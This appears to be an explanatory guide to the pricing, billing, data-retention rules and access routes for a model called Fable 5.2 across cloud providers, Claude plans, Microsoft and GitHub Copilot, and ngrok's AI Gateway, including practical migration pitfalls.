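Anthropic reports the number of units to the cloud provider every hour, and the provider invoices the customer for them every month. The units don't include tax. Customers can't buy credits in advance, so they can't use a prepaid balance to cap what a runaway agent spends.

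All Claude usage appears as a single line on the bill. If the total rises from 50,000 units to 80,000, the bill won't show whether people used more tokens, switched from Opus to Fable, or turned on fast mode. AWS customers can find the breakdown in the Claude Console, Anthropic's website for managing an account. Foundry also reports usage by model.

When a company has a negotiated discount, multiplying the month's tokens by Anthropic's list prices will give a higher figure than the bill. The difference should match the discount in the contract, so the finance team can use this calculation to check the bill.

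### What regional processing costs

Keeping processing in the United States adds 10% on several of these services, as it does on Anthropic's own API.

| Service | Global processing | US-only processing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform on AWS | $8 and $40 | $8.80 and $44 |
| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | $8 and $40 | $8.80 and $44 |
| Amazon Bedrock | $8 and $40 | Probably $8.80 and $44 |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed | $8 and $40 | Set by Google |

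The Foundry prices apply if Fable 5.2 is available with Azure hosting. Anthropic's October pricing documentation describes the US-only option, US Data Zone Standard, only for models hosted on Azure.

Amazon and Google set their own regional prices. ModelIndex.ai lists Fable 5.2 on Bedrock at Anthropic's rates, including the cache-read rate. But LLM Reference's *Using Claude Fable 5 on AWS Bedrock* (2026) gave prices of $11 and $55 for Fable 5 in October, 10% more than Anthropic charged for that model. The most likely explanation is that one site recorded the global price and the other a regional one.

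Bedrock customers choose between global and US-only processing with a prefix on the model's name, `global.` or `us.`. A developer who copies an example with the `us.` prefix by accident could add 10% to the bill, or $10,000 on $100,000 of monthly usage. Companies with no legal or contractual reason to keep data in the US can avoid this by checking which prefix their software uses.

### The 30-day data rule

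Anthropic requires every prompt sent to Fable 5.2 and every reply to be kept for 30 days, whichever cloud the customer uses. The rule took effect on June 9, the day Fable 5 came out, and covers all Fable and Mythos models released since, which Anthropic calls Covered Models.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the reason. Some attacks can't be detected from a single request. Someone trying to get around the safeguards might send hundreds of slightly different versions of the same prompt, hoping that one works, and a spying operation might spread its work over many sessions. Anthropic has to compare requests over time to find these patterns.

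By default, no one at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can see them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log records every access. Anthropic doesn't use the data for training without permission. It deletes the data after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise or its systems have flagged the content. It may keep flagged content for up to two years.

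The rule mainly affects organizations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic normally stores no prompts or replies once it has answered. If they haven't turned on retention or received an exemption, their requests to Fable can fail with an error. They don't have to change the setting for every project, but the steps depend on the service:

- On the Claude API and Claude Platform on AWS, they turn on retention for one workspace, and the others keep zero retention. Anthropic handles the stored data.
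- On Bedrock and the Google-managed service, they turn it on in the cloud's own settings. The data stays with Amazon or Google.
- On Foundry, they create a separate Azure subscription for Fable.

The Anthropic-managed service on Google Cloud follows the same retention policy as the Claude API.

In June, the AWS News Blog told customers that to use Fable 5, they had to let Bedrock share their data with Anthropic, which required human review. Anthropic now says the retained data stays in AWS. A company that rejected Fable in June because of this condition may want to reconsider Bedrock.

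### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Many banks, hospitals and law firms found it difficult to use a model that required data retention. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) for them, which it had designed with more than 100 customers and the three cloud companies.

Under EFS, customers can store their prompts and replies in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen passwords or attempts to develop biological weapons. The systems send any warnings to the customer, and no one at Anthropic needs to read the conversations.

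Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company charges for storing and moving the data. Text should cost very little to store. A billion tokens of English take up about 4 gigabytes, which costs well under a dollar a month to store, while sending them to Fable as ordinary input costs $8,000. Staff time could cost far more. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer has to staff the queue of warnings.

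EFS can also make some work more expensive, though Anthropic's rates stay the same. Customers on EFS can't submit new batch jobs, so work that would cost $1,000 with the batch discount costs $2,000 as ordinary requests. They also lose Anthropic-hosted Managed Agents, and those who use their own encryption keys can't make Fable return answers in a fixed data format. Prompt caching and fast mode still work.

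Anthropic is introducing EFS in phases. In late November, its product page still described EFS as unavailable, but by early December its documentation listed EFS among the arrangements it offers for the Claude API. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that applying doesn't guarantee access.

Until EFS is ready for them, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero data retention. Anthropic notifies the organizations that qualify, including some that buy through a cloud provider. The 30-day rule applies to everyone else.

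Anthropic plans to support EFS on all three clouds with equivalent controls. AWS customers would keep the data in Amazon S3, Google customers in Google Cloud Storage and Azure customers in Azure Blob Storage. So far, the list of features that work with EFS covers only Anthropic's direct API, so cloud customers may want to ask when EFS will reach their service and whether they would lose the same features.

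### Choosing a service

A company that wants its cloud provider to be the data processor has two options, Bedrock and the Google-managed service. Managed Agents is available only on services operated by Anthropic, and fast mode is not available on AWS. The prices below are for global processing, per million input and output tokens.

| Service | Operator | Who sends the bill | Standard price | Fast mode |
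|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | AWS | $8 and $40 | No |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS, in CCUs | $8 and $40 | No |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Google | $8 and $40 | Yes, at Google's price |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Anthropic | Google | $8 and $40 | $16 and $80 |
| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Microsoft, in CCUs | $8 and $40 | $16 and $80 |
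| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft, in CCUs | $8 and $40, if available | No |

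## Access through Claude subscriptions, Microsoft Copilot and ngrok

Customers can also use Fable 5.2 without buying tokens from Anthropic or a cloud company. Claude subscribers get it in Anthropic's own apps, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub offer it in their Copilot products, and ngrok sells it through a gateway. Depending on the Claude plan, the same work can be included at no extra cost or charged at the full list price.

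### What each Claude plan includes

Every paid Claude plan offers Fable 5.2. Subscribers on the more expensive plans can use up to half of their weekly usage limit on Fable models at no extra cost. Subscribers on other plans pay for it with usage credits, on top of their subscription.

| Plan or seat | How people pay for Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Pro | Usage credits |
| Max and Ultra | Subscription, up to 50% of the weekly limit |
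| Team, standard seat | Usage credits |
| Team, premium seat | Subscription, up to 50% of the weekly limit |
| Seat-based Enterprise, standard seat | Probably usage credits |
| Seat-based Enterprise, premium seat | Subscription, up to 50% of the weekly limit |

The rule for standard Enterprise seats comes from a version of Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* written for Fable 5.1. It probably applies to Fable 5.2 too, since Anthropic has kept the rest of that arrangement. Anthropic also sells Enterprise plans without seat-based limits, where companies pay for what their staff use.

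Fable draws on the same weekly limit as the other Claude models and uses it up faster. A Max subscriber who has used 70% of the week's limit on Opus has only 30% left for Fable, not 50%. A subscriber who reaches the Fable limit before the weekly limit can switch to another model for the rest of the week or buy credits to keep using Fable.

### How access has changed since June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and withdrew it within days because of US export controls. Mehta (2026), in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, describes a block on users outside the United States, but HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026) says Anthropic disabled the model worldwide. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout GitHub Copilot on June 12, which fits the second account better. The model returned on July 1 with a 50% usage limit, according to Montti (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is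 Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. Anthropic planned to make subscribers pay with credits from July 8, but extended the free access several times, until July 19. On July 20, Sood (2026), in *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all*, reported that Max and Team Premium subscribers got Fable 5 for up to half their limits, while Pro and Team Standard users paid with credits. Anthropic blamed the staggered rollout on unexpectedly high demand, which made its computing needs hard to predict. The July rule still holds for Fable 5.2, and Ultra subscribers now have the same terms as Max subscribers.

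### What Fable costs on credits

Subscribers buy usage credits in advance, and Anthropic charges for Fable at API rates, according to claudefa.st, an independent guide to Claude Code. The table shows what the example agent session from earlier sections would add to a customer's bill.

| Customer | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| API customer | $5.00 | $2.80 |
| Pro subscriber with plan usage left | $5.00 | Nothing extra |
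| Max subscriber below the Fable limit | Nothing extra | Nothing extra |
| Max subscriber at the Fable limit, with other usage left | $5.00 | Nothing extra |

Pro costs $20 a month, Notebookcheck reports, so four such sessions on Fable would double a Pro subscriber's monthly spending.

Anthropic's advice to start with Opus applies even more strongly to Pro subscribers than to API customers. Running the session on Fable instead costs an API customer $2.20 more, but it costs a Pro subscriber with usage left $5.00 more. But a Max subscriber who rarely reaches the weekly limit saves no money by leaving allowance unused, and may as well try Fable on the harder jobs.

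Vonk argues that the token price doesn't matter to subscribers, only how quickly they use up their weekly limit. This is true of usage the subscription covers, but people who pay with credits benefit from the November price cut because their charges follow the API rates. The example session would have cost a Pro subscriber $6.25 on Fable 5.1. Anthropic still offers the older versions to subscribers, so they may want to check that the app has Fable 5.2 selected.

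A company on a Team plan can use the same figures to decide who needs a premium seat. If a premium seat cost $80 a month more than a standard one, it would pay for itself in Fable usage after 16 example sessions a month, provided those sessions fit within half of the weekly limit. For someone who uses Fable once a week, a standard seat with credits would be cheaper.

### The November launch offers

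Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 Startangebote*, the German version of its launch offers page, describes two kinds of extra Fable usage for subscribers.

Pro subscribers and people with standard Team seats could use Fable for a week without credits, up to half of their weekly limit, and also got one reset. Digital Matters' *Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists November 16 as the last day of the free week. These users now need credits again.

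In July, Anthropic had instead given eligible users on the same plans a one-time $100 credit that they could spend on any model. At Fable 5's rates, it would have covered 11 of the example sessions.

People whose plans already included Fable got between one and three resets, depending on how long they had been paying.

| Time since the first paid bill | Resets |
|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 1 |
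| 6 to 12 months | 2 |
| More than 12 months | 3 |

A reset restores the part of the weekly limit that the subscriber has used on Fable. In Anthropic's example, someone who has used 80% of the limit, 50% on Fable and 30% on other models, goes back to 30% used. The reset also clears all usage, including usage of other models, from the five-hour limit, a shorter cap that applies to most accounts.

A reset is most useful soon after a subscriber reaches the Fable limit, with several days of the week left. It then restores 50% of the weekly limit, whereas a subscriber who resets after using only 10% on Fable gets just that 10% back. Waiting too long also wastes the reset, because the weekly limit renews anyway.

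Someone who used all three resets this way in one week could spend the equivalent of two full weekly limits on Fable, four times the usual maximum.

Resets went only to accounts with paid billing before 10 a.m. Pacific time on November 9. For Team and Enterprise seats, Anthropic counts time from the organization's first paid bill rather than the employee's start date. An employee with a premium seat who joined on November 8 could get three resets if the organization was a long-standing customer. People who had canceled and come back kept credit for the time since their first bill.

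The offers didn't cover the free plan, standard seats on seat-based Enterprise plans, or self-service and usage-based Enterprise plans. Resets expire, and subscribers lose any unused ones if they cancel or downgrade. Subscribers can't undo a reset or transfer it to someone else.

### Microsoft's Copilot products

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products, all separate from Microsoft Foundry and each with its own rules.

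| Product | Rollout began | Who can use Fable 5.2 | Administrator control | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Cowork | November 11 | "Eligible users" | Microsoft 365 admin center | None announced |
| Copilot Studio | November 11 | "Eligible users" | Microsoft 365 admin center | None announced |
| GitHub Copilot | November 9 | Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans | Off by default on Business and Enterprise | Anthropic's list price |

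Microsoft's *Available today* (2026) confirms Fable 5.2 only for Copilot Cowork, which carries out longer office tasks, and Copilot Studio, which is for building agents. It doesn't mention the Copilot features inside Word or Excel, so Fable 5.2 may not be available there.

Microsoft doesn't define "eligible users" in the announcement or give a price for using the model. Availability may vary by region and organization. A company that wants Fable for its office staff needs to check its admin center and ask how Microsoft will charge for it.

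Copilot's main attraction is that it can give Fable information from the organization's files, meetings, chats and business data. A Microsoft system called Work IQ provides this information, limited to what each user already has permission to see. A developer using the API would have to build those connections. Microsoft says the extra context makes answers more accurate but offers no measurements.

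Microsoft's announcement also doesn't mention Anthropic's 30-day data rule, so administrators with strict data policies should ask how the rule applies before they allow the model. Microsoft lists a separate announcement, dated November 5, about bringing Claude models in Copilot into its EU Data Boundary, the area where it promises to keep European customers' data. Fable 5.2 came out four days later, so European customers should check whether the commitment covers it.

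### GitHub Copilot

GitHub (2026) began gradually rolling out Fable 5.2 in GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, on the day of the model's release. Copilot users can choose it on GitHub's website and mobile app, in the Copilot command-line tool, and in code editors including Visual Studio Code, JetBrains IDEs and Xcode. The Max plan that GitHub lists is unrelated to Anthropic's plan of the same name.

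GitHub charges for Fable 5.2 by usage, at the provider's list price. Its announcement gives no multiplier for premium requests, a unit that GitHub has used to charge for more expensive models. If GitHub also applies Anthropic's cache rates, the example session should cost $5.00, the same as on the API.

Costs could still rise quickly in a large team. If 50 developers each run two such sessions on 21 working days a month, the monthly total at list prices is $10,500 on Fable and $5,880 on Opus 5.5. An administrator who turns on Fable may want to tell developers which jobs justify the higher price.

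In GitHub's early tests, Fable 5.2 solved more tasks than Fable 5.1 with fewer steps and tool calls. Fewer steps usually means fewer tokens, so the cost per task could fall by more than the 20% price cut. But GitHub didn't publish figures or the effort setting. Artificial Analysis found a large increase in tokens at max effort, and the two results may differ because the effort settings did.

On Business and Enterprise plans, an administrator must turn on a policy in GitHub Copilot's settings before anyone can use Fable 5.2. Turning it on also counts as acknowledging that Anthropic will retain prompts and replies. Claude models other than Fable still run with zero data retention in GitHub Copilot, so a company can leave the policy off and keep using Opus on the old terms.

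Some enterprises can use Fable with zero data retention too, but only until December 31. After that, GitHub will require Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's system for monitoring data that the customer can store itself. Companies have to ask their GitHub account team whether they qualify for the exemption, because GitHub Support can't decide. An administrator still has to turn on the policy after GitHub approves the company.

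A company that already relies on the exemption has only a few weeks to arrange the new safeguards or move its developers to another model. Switching models is fairly easy in Copilot, where Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 kept working when GitHub suspended Fable 5 in June.

### ngrok's AI Gateway

ngrok is a company that helps developers connect software over the internet. Its AI Gateway has offered Fable 5.2 at Anthropic's list prices since November 10, under the name `anthropic/claude-fable-5-2`.

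Customers pay with ngrok credits or through their own Anthropic key. A large customer with a negotiated discount should probably use its own key, because Anthropic then calculates the bill.

A gateway is most useful to a company that changes models often. ngrok lets customers create a virtual model, a name that stands for a list of real models. Programs send requests to that name, and the gateway sends them to the model at the top of the list. An administrator can move every program from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 by editing the list once, without changing any code. If the US government suspended Fable again, a company could switch to another model the same way.

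ngrok's gateway also removes several settings from requests before passing them on, either because ngrok doesn't support them for Fable 5.2 or because the model doesn't accept them.

| Setting in the request | What the gateway does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `speed: "fast"` | Removes it | Standard speed at the standard price |
| `temperature`, `top_p`, `top_k` | Removes them | The program can't adjust how varied the answers are |
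| `reasoning_effort`, in OpenAI's format | Removes it | The program can't set effort this way |

The request still succeeds when the gateway removes fields, so a developer might not notice. The `Ngrok-AIG-Removed-Params` response header lists every removed field, and programs that depend on any of these settings should check it.

The ngrok gateway accepts requests in both Anthropic's format and OpenAI's chat completions format, but customers can set Claude's effort only in Anthropic's. A program written for OpenAI's models might set `reasoning_effort` to low to save money. If the gateway removes that setting, Fable will presumably run at its default effort level, high, which can cost much more.

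In the short request from the first section, 2,000 thinking tokens raised the cost from 4 cents to 12. Sending 10,000 such requests a day would cost $1,200 instead of $400. The model might still do some thinking at low effort, so the real difference could be smaller. Developers can avoid the problem by using Anthropic's format and setting effort there.

### Requests that Fable 5.2 rejects

Anthropic returns a 400 error, the standard web code for an invalid request, for four kinds of request that Fable 5.1 accepted. They include:

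- requests that set `thinking` to `enabled` or `disabled`
- requests that force the model to use a tool.

ngrok's documentation for Anthropic models has the full list of four. The errors come from Anthropic, so developers who call its API directly need to make the same checks. Digital Matters likewise advises against switching production software before testing it for these changes.

The gateway doesn't protect a program from these errors. For example, a company's invoice-reading program might turn off thinking to keep costs down and use a virtual model with Fable 5.1 at the top of the list.

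1. An administrator puts Fable 5.2 above Fable 5.1.
2. The next request goes to Fable 5.2 with `thinking` still set to `disabled`.
3. Anthropic returns a 400 error.
4. The gateway passes the error to the program and doesn't try Fable 5.1, which would have accepted the request.

Every invoice now fails, although nobody has changed the program. Its developers may spend a while looking for a fault in their own code before learning that someone edited the list.

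To fix the program, they need to leave out `thinking` and set effort instead. The model will then probably use thinking tokens on at least some invoices, which adds to the cost. If each invoice is the size of the short request, 250 thinking tokens are enough to cancel the 20% price cut. Low effort is the obvious setting to test first, and a cheaper model may be better for such simple work.

Forced tool use needs a different fix. Developers often use it to make sure a model returns data, such as the date, supplier and total from an invoice, in a form their software can read. They could ask Anthropic's API for a fixed data format instead. If the model must take a particular action, they could say so in the instructions and have their program check that the model did it.

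The safest way to switch is to test every program before changing the virtual model. Developers can send a sample of each program's requests directly to `anthropic/claude-fable-5-2`, check for 400 errors and removed settings, and compare the token counts with those from Fable 5.1. Once every program passes, the administrator can change the list. Other gateways may remove different settings or handle errors differently, so a program that works on ngrok may still fail elsewhere.
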